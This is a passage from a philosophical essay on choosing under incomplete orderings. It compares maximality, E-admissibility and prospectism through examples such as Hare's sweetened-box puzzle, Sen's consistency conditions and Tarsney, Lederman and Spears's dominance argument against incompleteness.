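The two functions rank every pair of options in opposite ways, so the social ordering doesn't rank any pair. Optimality therefore permits none of the options, while maximality and strong maximality both permit all three. E-admissibility permits x and y but forbids z, because z isn't best under any weighting. Its weighted score is always 4, while x and y score 10w and 10(1 − w), which add up to 10, so at least one of them always scores 5 or more.

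*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) distinguishes maximality, which allows a different weighting for each rival, from E-admissibility, which requires a single weighting that favours the option over all its rivals. Option z is maximal because u₂ favours it over x and u₁ favours it over y, but it is not E-admissible because no single weighting favours it over both.

Maximality permits whatever is best under some completion of the ordering. No option ranks above a maximal option, so we can always build a completion with it at the top. In the example, any order of x, y and z is a completion, including the orders that start with z. E-admissibility is stricter because it counts only the completions that come from weighted sums.

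Whether z is permissible therefore depends on whether weighted sums are the only reasonable way to fill the gaps. If u₁ and u₂ measure the welfare of two people, someone who gives priority to the worse off might take the square root of each score before adding them. Then x and y would each total about 3.2, and z would total 4. As Jitendranath points out, Levi's rule uses more mathematical structure than Sen's. Sen's rule, maximality, uses only the ordering, so its verdicts don't change when we rescale the numbers.

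The main argument for the stricter rule is that the city would do better to choose between x and y by a fair coin toss than to choose z. The toss has an average score of 5 on both functions, which beats z on both. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, shows that a random mixture can beat a maximal option in this way, but not an E-admissible one. The argument assumes that a gamble is worth its average score, which is disputed when the outcomes are unranked. And if the scores are two people's welfare, the toss leaves one of them with nothing, while z guarantees each person 4.

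Troffaes also gives an example in which E-admissibility rules out the cautious choice. An agent knows only that a coin's chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%, and may pick one of six bets. One of them pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. This bet is not E-admissible, because for every possible chance of heads, some other bet has a higher expected payoff. But it is maximal, because no single bet does better across the whole range. It also has the best worst-case expected payoff, so an agent that wanted to guard against being wrong about the coin would choose it.

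### Consistency across menus

Sen proposed three conditions that relate an agent's permissible choices from one menu to its permissible choices from another.

- **Alpha:** an option permitted in a large menu is also permitted in any smaller menu that contains it. If x ∈ C(T) and x ∈ S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(S).
- **Beta:** if two options are both permitted in a small menu, any larger menu permits both or neither. If x, y ∈ C(S) and S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(T) if and only if y ∈ C(T).
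- **Gamma:** an option permitted in each of two menus is permitted in their combination. If x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T).

The table shows what happens when the ordering is transitive but incomplete. A is the clinics, A+ is the clinics with an extra nurse, and B is the preschools. They have the same scores as earlier.

| Rule | Permits from {A, A+, B} | Permits from {x, y, z} | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
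|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Nothing | Nothing | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Maximality | A+, B | x, y, z | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |
| E-admissibility | A+, B | x, y | Keeps | Breaks | Breaks |
| Strong maximality | A+, B | x, y, z | Keeps | Breaks | Keeps |

All four rules satisfy alpha, since removing options cannot give a remaining option a new rival. Optimality also satisfies the other two conditions, but only by permitting nothing from either menu. It needs transitivity to satisfy beta in general. The absence of cycles in which each option is better than the next is not enough, contrary to what Bradley suggests. Suppose p and q are equally good, q and r are equally good, and r is better than p. There is no such cycle, and p and q are both optimal when they are the only options. Once r is available, q remains optimal but p does not, which violates beta.

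Maximality violates beta in the extra-nurse case. It permits both A and B when they are the only options. When A+ becomes available, it rules out A because A+ is better, but still permits B because A+ and B are unranked. Bradley thinks this result is correct, and he seems right. Beta makes sense for equally good options, since anything better than one is better than the other. That isn't true of unranked options, which is why the small-improvement test can distinguish them from equally good ones.

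Bradley uses this point to infer an ordering from permissible choices. Two options are equally good if, in every menu containing both, either both are permissible or neither is. This works only if there are enough menus. Without an option like A+, which is better than one of the pair but not the other, A and B would look equally good.

A failure of gamma is harder to dismiss. In Jitendranath's example of the condition, someone who is among a university's best teachers of classical logic and also among its best teachers of non-classical logic should be among its best logic teachers. E-admissibility permits z when the only rival is x, and when the only rival is y, but forbids it when both are available. Levi considers this result correct. In *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006), he describes two leaders, George and Tony, who must agree on a policy for the Iraq War.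 George ranks staying the course first, then a phased withdrawal, then leaving at once. Tony's ranking is the reverse. If each of them places the phased withdrawal closer to his worst option than to his best, Levi's rule forbids it when all three options are available, but permits it against either alternative alone. The rule does permit a good enough compromise. In the city's case, z would become E-admissible once its two scores averaged at least 5.

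Which weightings support z depends on the menu. When only x and z are available, a heavy weight on schooling makes z best, but when y is added, the same weight makes y best. Bradley reports Sen's result that a rule satisfying alpha and gamma essentially reduces to pairwise comparisons. So anyone who rejects z for Levi's reason has to give up the idea that pairwise comparisons determine what is permissible.

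E-admissibility does satisfy another consistency condition, path independence. An agent can split a menu into parts, shortlist the permitted options from each part, and choose from the combined shortlist without changing the final result. If the city first compares x with z, both reach the shortlist, and z is eliminated when y joins them. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) states a theorem that a rule is path independent if and only if it collects the top option from each of several strict rankings. E-admissibility does this with one ranking for each weighting, and allowing ties makes no difference. Maximality is also path independent on finite menus when the ordering is transitive, so this property gives no reason to prefer either rule. For agents with sets of probabilities, *Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock 2020) gives a longer list of conditions for each rule that only that rule satisfies.

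### Is transitivity too demanding?

Bradley thinks transitivity is too strong a requirement for an incomplete ordering, because it can force comparisons that the evaluator has no grounds to make. He describes a teacher who knows her students' abilities only as ranges of marks.

| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher counts one student as better than another in a subject only if their ranges don't overlap. Ann is better than Bob in maths and their English ranges overlap, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Carol is better than Bob in maths but Bob is better than Carol in English, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's ranges overlap in both subjects, so the teacher leaves them unranked. But transitivity would require her to rank Ann above Carol, because she ranks Ann above Bob and Bob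 equal to Carol. Bradley thinks the teacher may rank Ann above Carol, but that rationality doesn't require it.

Maximality permits the teacher to give a prize to Ann or Carol, since nobody ranks above either. Bradley objects that Carol is only as good as Bob, whom maximality rules out. Under strong maximality, the teacher first rules out Bob, because Ann is better, and then Carol, because she is equal to someone already ruled out, which leaves only Ann.

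Bradley replaces transitivity with Suzumura consistency, a condition that the economist Kotaro Suzumura introduced in 1976. *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences* (2025) defines a relation as Suzumura consistent if there is no chain in which x₁ is better than x₂, each later option is at least as good as the next, and the last is at least as good as x₁. The teacher's relation is Suzumura consistent because she makes no comparison between Carol and Ann that would complete such a chain.

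The strongest argument for this condition is Suzumura's theorem that a relation has a completion if and only if it satisfies the condition. The condition is necessary because any completion would keep every link in a forbidden chain, and by transitivity x₁ would then be better than itself. An evaluator who satisfies the condition may not have drawn every implication of her judgements, but she can always complete the ranking without retracting any of them. This makes the condition a natural standard for what Sen calls tentative incompleteness, where the evaluation is still under way.

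Suzumura consistency also becomes ordinary transitivity when the relation is complete. Suppose x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z. If x were not at least as good as z, completeness would make z better than x, and the chain from z to x to y and back to z would violate Suzumura consistency. Sen endorses the condition partly for this reason and links it to maximality rather than optimality. Bradley adds that, on finite menus, strong maximality always permits at least one option if and only if the relation is Suzumura consistent. He also repeats an argument that consistency protects an agent from some kinds of exploitation through a sequence of trades.

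Jitendranath notes that some writers, including Sen at times, treat unranked maximal options as if they were equally good. This is harmless within a single menu, since the agent may pick any of them either way, but it fails as a ranking that holds across menus. If A+ is better than A and B is unranked against both, it would make B equal to both A and A+. A weaker condition that banned only cycles of strict betterness would allow this relation, which has no such cycle. But the relation has no completion, because it contains a forbidden chain in which A+ is better than A, A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as A+.

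Giving up transitivity has a drawback that Bradley does not discuss. The small-improvement argument uses transitivity to show that if A and B were equally good, A+ would be better than B. Suzumura consistency implies only that B is not at least as good as A+, so A and B could be equally good while A+ and B were unranked. Anyone who weakens transitivity in this way loses a main argument that gaps exist. The teacher could avoid the problem by describing Bob and Carol as unranked, since each is better at one subject and she has no rate for trading maths against English. Her relation would then be transitive, and strong maximality would permit Carol again. Neither of Bradley's proposals changes what an agent may do when the social ordering is already transitive.

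### Does maximality permit too much?

The more pairs of options an ordering leaves unranked, the more options are maximal. Under the Pareto ranking, almost any option can be maximal. Suppose one policy gives 999,999 people a welfare level of 10 and one person a level of 5. A second policy gives the 999,999 people a level of 1 and the one person a level of 6. Each policy is better for someone, so the two are unranked and maximality permits both. Levi complains that such weak standards can amount to having no standards at all, but his own rule, E-admissibility, also permits both policies. Troffaes notes that E-admissibility and maximality agree whenever there are only two options, and here the second policy is best if nearly all the weight goes to the one person who gains from it.

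Defenders can reply that the fault lies in the ordering rather than the rule, since a rule of choice can only be as strict as the rankings it works from. If we allow even rough comparisons of welfare, the second policy is worse unless the one person's welfare counts about nine million times as much as anyone else's, and no sensible range of exchange rates includes that ratio. Troffaes shows that under both rules, narrowing the set of admissible weightings never adds permitted options and may remove some. In the city's case, if the weight on health must lie between 0.45 and 0.7, x always scores at least 4.5 and so ranks above z. Maximality then permits only x and y, the same result Levi reached by changing the rule. If the weight must lie between 0.6 and 0.7, only x remains.

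Sen replies that even an ordering with many gaps can settle the most urgent questions. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would probably have disagreed about how large a role markets should have in a just society, but they agreed that abolishing slavery would make society more just. Sen says the same of ending famines and preventable epidemics. He accepts that reasoning alone cannot guide the choice among maximal options, and he sees no harm in leaving that choice open.

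These replies work best when the gaps are narrow or more study can close them. They are less reassuring in population ethics, where a critical range can leave a warmer world with millions of deaths unranked against a cooler one. Narrowing the range just to avoid permitting the warmer world would mean claiming to know more about the value of adding people than the argument for the range supports. Someone who keeps the range could still condemn the deaths by appealing to a duty not to kill. That duty would make the rule for choosing stricter than maximality, but it would not be part of the social ordering.

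Jitendranath denies that being maximal justifies choosing an option at all. He takes the case of Sophie, whom a Nazi guard forces to decide which of her two children will live. The two outcomes are unranked, so each is maximal, and if maximality were enough to justify a choice, Sophie would have a justified choice. Jitendranath finds this incredible. He defines a hard choice as one in which no option is justified, and he thinks any theory that implies Sophie's choice is not hard must be wrong.

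He also offers a proof from a principle about adding options. On this principle, if a menu is not a hard choice, and neither is the choice between a new option and any option permitted in that menu, then adding the new option cannot make the choice hard. Every menu with one or two options has a maximal option. So if being maximal is enough for justification, we can build up any finite menu one option at a time and never reach a hard choice. But if the ordering is transitive, the principle is unnecessary because every finite menu has a maximal option. The argument therefore depends on the claim that hard choices, in his sense, exist.

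A defender of maximality can reject that claim without making light of Sophie's situation. If both children will die unless she chooses, she has a reason to choose, and she isn't irrational whichever child she saves. But she still has no reason to save one child instead of the other. Maximality justifies making a choice, but not choosing one unranked option over another. An agent that must explain why it chose the option it did will therefore need something more than the rule, such as a tie-breaking procedure or asking the people affected.

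## How should an agent choose between gambles whose outcomes are unranked?

A city that opens clinics doesn't know how much illness they will prevent. Most public decisions are gambles of this kind, and the standard advice is to choose the option with the highest expected utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), calculating expected utility requires a probability for each possible outcome and a single utility function u. A gamble that yields outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ has an expected utility of Σ pᵢu(xᵢ).

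Doody (2019) points out in *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* that an agent with an incomplete ordering has no utility function that represents it. If the clinics (A) and the preschools (B) are unranked, a single function would have to give them equal scores. A+, the slightly improved A from the small-improvement test, would then score higher than B, although A+ and B are also unranked. Without a utility function, the agent has no expected utilities to compare, so it can't use expected utility theory to choose.

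Some rules, such as maximin, don't use utilities. Maximin selects the option with the best worst outcome. Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, reject it as absurdly pessimistic. They add that every option may well have the same worst possible outcome, in which case maximin permits them all.

### Expected multi-utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility from four axioms about gambles: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity rules out sudden jumps in the ranking as probabilities change slightly. Independence means that if we mix two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, their ranking stays the same. Robert Aumann asked in 1962 what remains of the theory without completeness, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness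 axiom*, gave a precise answer. If an ordering of gambles satisfies the other axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

where p(x) is the probability that gamble p yields x. The agent works out an average on each function and ranks two gambles only when all the functions agree.

The reason is geometric and easiest to see with a finite list of outcomes. Independence implies that the ranking of p and q depends only on the direction of p − q. Transitivity implies that two improvements add up to another improvement, so the directions that count as improvements form a convex cone. Continuity makes the cone closed. Every closed convex cone is an intersection of half-spaces, and each half-space corresponds to one utility function. If the ordering were complete, every direction or its opposite would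 lie in the cone, so one half-space, and therefore one utility function, would be enough.

The theorem describes a gamble only by the chance of each outcome and leaves out which events lead to which outcomes. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent may ignore that information.

### The sweetened box

The disagreement goes back to a puzzle in *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010). Someone tosses a fair coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets prize A and which gets prize B, then adds a small bonus, the sweetener, to one box. The agent sees which box gets the sweetener but not how the coin lands. Prize A scores 10 for health and 0 for schooling, prize B scores the reverse, and the sweetener adds 1 to both scores.

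| Box | Heads | Tails | Average for health | Average for schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetened | A+ (11, 1) | B+ (1, 11) | 6 | 6 |
| Plain | B (0, 10) | A (10, 0) | 5 | 5 |

The sweetened box has the higher average on both functions. But the agent is choosing between A+ and B if the coin landed heads, and between B+ and A if it landed tails. Both pairs are unranked, so an agent who looked inside both boxes would find neither prize better.

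Hare describes two ways to extend decision theory to this case. Under prospectism, which he cautiously favours, an option is permissible if and only if it has the highest expected utility on some completion of the agent's preferences. When there is no risk, prospectism permits the same options as maximality. In the puzzle, it requires the agent to take the sweetened box, because on every completion that box's expected utility exceeds the other's by ½[u(A+) − u(A)] + ½[u(B+) − u(B)], and both terms are positive.

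Under deferentialism, the agent may adopt whatever attitude it would have if it knew all the facts. *The Limits of Kindness*, a review of Hare's later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a rescue in which the agent would have no preference between saving one person in 3 hours and a different person in 2.5 hours. If the agent doesn't know who is in which place, deferentialism still allows the slower rescue.

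Bales and colleagues defend a principle, Competitiveness, that supports the same verdict. It permits an option if, in every state of the world, its outcome is not worse than that of any alternative. They restrict it to cases where the choice doesn't affect which state obtains. The plain box meets this condition, so Competitiveness permits taking it. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) call the matching principle about preferences statewise maximality, and they reject it in favour of stochastic dominance. On their definition, one gamble dominates another if it has at least as high a chance of yielding something at least as good as X, for every possible outcome X, and a higher chance for some X. Both boxes have a 50% chance of something at least as good as A, and likewise for B. Only the sweetened box has any chance of something at least as good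 as A+ or B+, so it dominates.

Taken literally, this definition gives the wrong result in other cases. Compare an even chance of A or B with an even chance of (11, 11) or a disaster that scores −100 on both scales. Each gamble has a 50% chance of something at least as good as A, and a 50% chance of something at least as good as B. Only the second can yield (11, 11), and both are certain to yield something at least as good as the disaster. The second gamble therefore dominates, although it averages −44.5 on each scale and the first averages 5. We can repair the definition by also comparing the chances of something at least as good as *either* A or B, which are 100% for the first gamble and 50% for the second, and by doing the same for every other set of outcomes. The sweetened box still dominates the plain one under the repaired definition. Francis and Gustafsson's main argument doesn't depend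 on the definition.

### Does it matter which state brings which outcome?

Bales and colleagues compare the puzzle with a simpler game, in which a single box contains A or B and the agent may take it with or without an extra dollar. The agent should take the dollar, since that is better whichever prize the box contains. The chances of each outcome are the same as with two boxes, so prospectism treats the two games alike. Bales and colleagues think an agent may treat them differently, because with two boxes, choosing the dollar also changes which prize the agent gets.

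Schoenfield (2014), in *Decision Making in the Face of Parity*, gives the strongest argument for permitting either box. A donor must deliver cash either to a meals programme for homeless people or to an arts programme in a poor school, and the two are on a par. One office is to the east and the other to the west, but she has forgotten which is which. She then notices that she could help a traveller with a heavy suitcase by driving east. Going east now has the higher expected value on every utility function, yet she is certain that its result will be neither better nor worse than that of going west. Schoenfield argues that we care about expected value only because it helps us achieve value, so requiring the donor to go east is an "expected-value fetish", like a doctor's insisting on spinach over kale while knowing that neither is healthier.

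Francis and Gustafsson reply that an agent can't always adopt the attitudes it knows it would have with full information. Suppose one bet pays A+ on heads and A on tails, and another pays the reverse. The agent should be indifferent between them now, even though it knows it will prefer one once the coin lands. So a defender of deference has to explain why agents may defer to a future lack of preference but not to a future lack of indifference.

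They also deny that concern for outcomes favours Schoenfield's side. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and a poet has a financial reason to choose law and a reason of fulfilment to choose poetry. If a coin toss decides which career goes in which of two boxes, and one box adds a dollar to the salary, the reasons of fulfilment balance out and the financial reasons favour the box with the dollar. In the city's case, the sweetened box is better on average for both health and schooling. (Francis and Gustafsson use the same reasoning against another principle, Negative Dominance.) Schoenfield could answer that the agent will get one prize or the other rather than an average.

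Their direct argument relies on transitivity and the sure-thing principle rather than on averages. The sure-thing principle lets an agent ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. Let N be an outcome worse than A and B in every respect, such as funding neither programme, and suppose there are three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
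| G₁ | A | B | N |
| G₂ | N | B | A |
| G₃ | B | N | A |
| G₄ | B | A | N |

1. G₁ and G₂ both yield B in state 2, so the agent can ignore that state. In the other two, they differ only in which state brings A and which brings N. A is better than N in every respect, so the agent has no reason to care which of two equally likely states brings it. G₁ and G₂ are equally good.
2. For the same reason, G₂ and G₃ are equally good, since they differ only by a swap of B and N.
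3. G₃ and G₄ are also equally good, since they differ only by a swap of A and N.
4. By transitivity, G₁ and G₄ are equally good. Both yield N in state 3, so the agent can ignore it. What remains is a swap of A and B, which must therefore make no difference either.

The plain box, which holds B on heads and A on tails, is then exactly as good as a box that holds A on heads and B on tails. The sweetened box is better than that second box however the coin lands, so by transitivity it is also better than the plain box.

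This argument is strong because the only swaps it assumes to be harmless are those where one outcome is better in every respect. Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, reaches the same result with two buttons. One button moves prize A from tails to heads, and the other moves prize B from heads to tails. The coin is fair, so the agent should be indifferent between pushing each button and not pushing it. Pushing neither gives the plain box, and pushing both gives its mirror image. This version assumes that having one prize doesn't change how much the other is worth. Doody concludes that people who want to permit the plain box should give up transitivity.

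Hare argued more simply that the dollar gives the agent a reason to take the sweetened box, and that the agent has no reason to take the plain one. Bales and colleagues answer with a case in which a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a suit shop and which gets a voucher for a casual clothes shop. The right-hand box also contains a dollar, and if the coin landed heads, each box contains a suit.

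| Box | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Suit voucher, suit, dollar | Casual voucher, dollar |
| Left | Casual voucher, suit | Suit voucher |

The recipient would much prefer a suit and a casual voucher to any other combination, so he should take the left box. But if we list the contents separately, both boxes offer a chance of each voucher and of a suit, and only the right one offers a dollar. This refutes Hare's way of counting reasons but not prospectism, which evaluates whole outcomes and can also recommend the left box.

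### The price of each answer

Doody (2019) describes a case that is harder for prospectism. In the city example, the agent can either take the first box with a certain bonus of 0.85 on each scale or roll a die. If the die lands on 2 to 6, the agent gets the first box with a bonus of 1. If it lands on 1, the agent gets the other box with no bonus. The certain option averages 5.85 on both scales and the roll averages 5.83, so prospectism requires the certain option. Yet the roll never gives a worse outcome than the certain option, and five times out of six it gives a better one.

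A prospectist can explain the verdict with arithmetic. Choosing the roll gains 0.15 in five cases out of six and loses 0.85 on average in the sixth, which is a small loss overall. But in the sixth case the two outcomes are unranked whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the loss appears only when we average over the two. Doody thinks the agent's knowledge that the roll is never worse and probably better should carry some weight, and prospectism gives it none.

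The opposing view can't simply require agents to choose options that are never worse and sometimes better. Bales and colleagues call this principle Strong Competitiveness and find it plausible, but Francis and Gustafsson show that a principle of this kind produces cycles.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H₁ | A+ | B | A |
| H₂ | A | A+ | B |
| H₃ | B | A | A+ |

H₁ is better than H₂ in state 1 and unranked against it in the other two states. In the same way, H₂ is better than H₃ in state 2, and H₃ is better than H₁ in state 3. The principle would make each gamble better than the next, and the last better than the first. Doody therefore argues only that an agent may choose such options.

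He also considers a compromise that requires taking the sweetened box in Hare's puzzle but permits the die roll. Suppose the first box has a two-dollar bonus, and the agent can improve the second box with either one dollar or a lottery ticket worth slightly less than a dollar. The compromise forbids taking the second box with the dollar but permits taking it with the ticket, because the ticket might win. So replacing the dollar with a less valuable bonus would make the second box permissible, which is hard to accept.

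Doody proves that this trouble is general. Given transitivity and a few modest assumptions, an agent must sometimes prefer one option to another that is never worse and probably better. He thinks the most promising responses are to accept this result or give up transitivity. An agent that makes many choices has a good reason to accept the result. If it faces Hare's puzzle 1,000 times and the benefits add up, always taking the sweetened box gives a better total on both scales than always taking the plain one, unless heads comes up fewer than 450 or more than 550 times. The chance of that is well under 1%. Schoenfield's donor was certain that neither direction would turn out better, but an agent comparing these two policies can be almost certain that one will. This reason applies to an AI system that makes thousands of small allocations, but it may not apply to a city that makes a single large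 choice.

### Voting among completions

Prospectism often permits several options. If A+, A and B are available and there is no risk, for example, it permits A+ and B but not A. Kaivanto (2016), in *Ensemble Prospectism*, proposes applying a voting rule to all the completions. Leaving out ties, there are three, listed here with the best option first: A+, B, A; B, A+, A; and A+, A, B. Under Borda's rule, the top option in each completion gets two points, the next gets one and the last gets none. A+ gets 5 points in total, B gets 3 and A gets 1, so the agent must choose A+. Kaivanto wants to stop the agent from trading A+ for B and then B for A, which prospectism allows.

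He argues that A+ also has a better than even chance of having the higher utility. This assumes that a ranking exists and we just don't know it. If A+ and B really are unranked, neither has the higher utility. The vote also depends on which options we include. With only A+ and B on the menu, there are two strict completions, one ranking A+ higher and the other ranking B higher, so the vote is tied. Adding A breaks the tie in favour of A+, although nobody would choose A. If we then add B+, it ties with A+. In Hare's puzzle, by contrast, no vote is needed because all the completions agree that the sweetened box is better.

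### Public programmes with uncertain effects

Suppose a city can fund programme P or programme Q. Each will improve either health (A) or schooling (B), and P also comes with a small grant that adds 1 to both scores. The verdicts depend on how the two programmes' effects are related.

| Effects of P and Q | Prospectism | Competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one will improve health, and each is equally likely to be the one | Requires P | Permits either |
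| Each has an even chance of improving health, independently of the other | Requires P | Permits P, and is silent about Q |
| Exactly one will improve health, and the chance that it is P is one in six | Permits either | Permits either |

The first row is Hare's puzzle, but real programmes will rarely be so neatly opposed. In the second row, both programmes improve the same thing half the time, and in those cases P is better. Q's outcome is therefore no longer certain to be as good as P's or unranked with it, so Competitiveness doesn't imply that Q is permissible. Bales and colleagues point out that Deferentialism doesn't satisfy Strong Competitiveness, so it may still permit Q.

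In the third row, P averages 2.7 for health and 9.3 for schooling, while Q averages 8.3 and 1.7. The programmes are unranked, and the grant is too small to change that. With these two utility functions, P has the higher average on both scales only if its chance of improving health is between 45% and 55%. Hare's version is stricter because it includes completions that place A and B arbitrarily far apart, so it requires P only if the chances are exactly even. Bales and colleagues think this undermines prospectism, since in the one-box game the agent should take the dollar whatever the chances. But the result seems reasonable for public programmes. If Q is much more likely to improve health and P is much more likely to improve schooling, choosing between them means weighing health against schooling, and the ordering provides no way to do that.

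When the two scores measure the welfare of two groups of people, there is a further reason to choose P in the first row. Each group's expected welfare is 6 under P and 5 under Q, so both would ask for P if the city consulted them beforehand. An official who chose Q could truthfully tell them afterwards that the outcome was no worse overall, but she could not have given either group a reason to prefer Q in advance.

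Schoenfield's permission also requires the agent to be certain that the outcomes are unranked. She accepts that if the donor thinks the two charities might be equally good, or that one might be better, a plausible theory would recommend helping the traveller. A city that has compared health and schooling only roughly can't rule out either possibility. Even on her view, it should therefore choose P in the first row unless it has good grounds for thinking that the outcomes really are unranked.

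## Do dominance principles show that the social ordering must be complete?

In Hare's puzzle, the sweetened box might contain A+ and the plain box might contain A. One possible outcome of the sweetened box is therefore better than one of the plain box, even though the two never occur in the same state. In *Share the Sugar* (retitled *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* in the 2025 version), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) describe a pair of gambles in which no possible outcome of one is better than any possible outcome of the other, and they use it to argue against gaps in the social ordering.

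The argument uses two principles about gambles, which they call lotteries.

- **Negative Dominance:** one lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
- **Personal Good:** suppose every possible person has the same chance of existing under both lotteries. If the first lottery gives each person at least as high a chance of a life at least as good as l, for every life l, then it is at least as good overall. If it also gives somebody a higher chance for some l, it is better overall.

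The 2024 draft states a slightly weaker form of Negative Dominance, which requires only that some outcome of the better lottery be at least as good as some outcome of the other. The difference doesn't affect the argument, because all the relevant outcomes are unranked.

Negative Dominance is hard to deny when the ordering is complete. It then means that lottery A is not better than lottery B if every outcome of B is at least as good as every outcome of A. The argument for keeping the principle when the ordering is incomplete is that an agent ends up with only one outcome of a lottery. If no outcome of A would be preferable to any outcome of B, it is hard to see what could require the agent to choose A.

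Personal Good extends the Pareto principle from outcomes to prospects. It is an *ex ante* principle, meaning that it applies to people's chances before the outcome is known. It assumes little about risk, since it applies only when one prospect stochastically dominates another for the same person. It also requires each person's chance of existing to stay the same, so it does not compare existence with non-existence.

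### Two artists or two bankers

Suppose two people could each become an artist (life a) or a banker (life b). Neither life is better for either person, and a small pay rise for the artist (life a+) doesn't change this. Each life has a score for creative freedom and a score for financial security, with a at (10, 0), b at (0, 10) and a+ at (11, 1). A fair coin decides who gets which life.

| | Heads | Tails | Average |
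|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1, first person | a | b | (5, 5) |
| Lottery 1, second person | b | a | (5, 5) |
| Lottery 1, total | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |
| Lottery 2, first person | a+ | b | (5.5, 5.5) |
| Lottery 2, second person | a+ | b | (5.5, 5.5) |
| Lottery 2, total | (22, 2) | (0, 20) | (11, 11) |

Under Lottery 1, each person has an even chance of a or b. Under Lottery 2, each has an even chance of a+ or b. Since a+ is better than a, both people have better prospects under Lottery 2, so by Personal Good it is the better lottery.

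But Lottery 1 is certain to produce one artist and one banker, while Lottery 2 produces either two well-paid artists or two bankers. If the two lives are unranked, neither two artists nor two bankers should be ranked against one of each. No outcome of Lottery 2 is then better than any outcome of Lottery 1, so by Negative Dominance Lottery 2 is not better, which contradicts the other principle.

The proof itself doesn't use the scores. It needs three further assumptions.

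- Richness: the social ordering covers lotteries like these.
- Incomparability Transmission: if two outcomes differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, the outcomes are incomparable too.
- Small Improvements: if an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can slightly improve or worsen one person's life in it and leave it incomparable with both.

Richness is a harmless assumption here because the two lotteries are ordinary. Small Improvements is close to the definition of a gap in the ordering. The formal proof improves only one artist's life, so it compares a pair of artists, one of them better paid, with a pair made up of an artist and a banker.

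Someone might reply that these outcomes do have a ranking. The better-paid artist is better off than the ordinary artist in the mixed pair, and the other person's two possible lives are unranked, so the change is better for one person and worse for nobody. Tarsney and colleagues answer that ranking outcomes this way produces cycles, much like the principle Sakamoto criticises. If b+ is a slightly better banker's life, then (a+, b) would rank above (a, a+), (a, a+) above (b+, a), (b+, a) above (b, b+), and (b, b+) above (a+, b).

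An egalitarian might instead think it is better for two people to have the same life than different lives. Lottery 2 could then have better outcomes, and Negative Dominance would no longer apply. The example still works if we put the improvement in Lottery 1. Lottery 1 is then better by Personal Good, and the egalitarian has even less reason to think its mixed outcomes are better than those of Lottery 2.

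### Populations and unequal distributions

The same construction works when b is non-existence. Suppose again that the critical range is from 0 to 10, and let a be a life at level 5 and a+ a life at level 6. Lottery 1 creates one of two possible people at level 5, depending on the coin flip. Lottery 2 creates both at level 6 on heads and neither on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of existing under both lotteries, so Personal Good applies and favours Lottery 2.

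| Critical level | Lottery 1 | Lottery 2, heads | Lottery 2, tails | Lottery 2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | −5 | −8 | 0 | −4 |

Each outcome of Lottery 2 is better than that of Lottery 1 at some critical levels and worse at others, so the outcomes are unranked. But Lottery 2's average is 1 higher at every critical level. A critical-range view that ranks gambles by these averages therefore satisfies Personal Good and violates Negative Dominance. The construction also applies to Bader's view, which leaves all populations of different sizes unranked. The construction doesn't need Incomparability Transmission, because these views directly imply that adding the person leaves the outcomes unranked.

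To create a conflict between total welfare and equality, we can replace the two people with two groups of two. An equal package gives each member of a group 50, and an unequal package gives one member 100 and the other 10. Suppose the ordering leaves the packages unranked because one is more equal and the other has a higher total. Under Lottery 1, a coin toss determines which group gets which package. Under Lottery 2, both groups get the equal package on heads, except that one person gets 51, and both get the unequal package on tails. Nobody has worse prospects under Lottery 2 and one person has better ones, yet each of its outcomes may be unranked against each outcome of Lottery 1.

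This version requires the packages to be "strongly incomparable", meaning that replacing one with the other in any group leaves the outcomes unranked, whatever happens to everyone else. That is a substantial assumption for an egalitarian, who may care about the pattern across the whole population. Tarsney and colleagues respond that the argument needs only one suitable pair of distributions, and that they cannot think of a plausible incomplete ordering without one. Still, the theorem does not apply to an incomplete ordering that has no such pair.

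Sen's range of exchange rates has the same problem. In the earlier example, one policy gives two people 6 and 2, the other gives them 3 and 4, and the exchange rate w is between 0.5 and 2. If one group of two people receives the first package and another group receives the second, the total value is 9 + 6w. If both groups receive the first package, and the first member of one group gets an extra 0.2, the total is 12.2 + 4w. If both receive the second, it is 6 + 8w. Each of the last two totals is higher than 9 + 6w at some exchange rates and lower at others, but their average, 9.1 + 6w, is always higher.

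### The conflict with Independence

Negative Dominance also raises a problem when only one person's preferences are at stake. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) describes Mira, who likes marbles and matchsticks but has no settled rate for trading one for the other. She has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two marbles for four matchsticks, written (4, −2). She also has no preference between keeping what she has and giving up two matchsticks for four marbles, written (−2, 4). In the Hard Game, a coin flip decides which of the two trades she makes.

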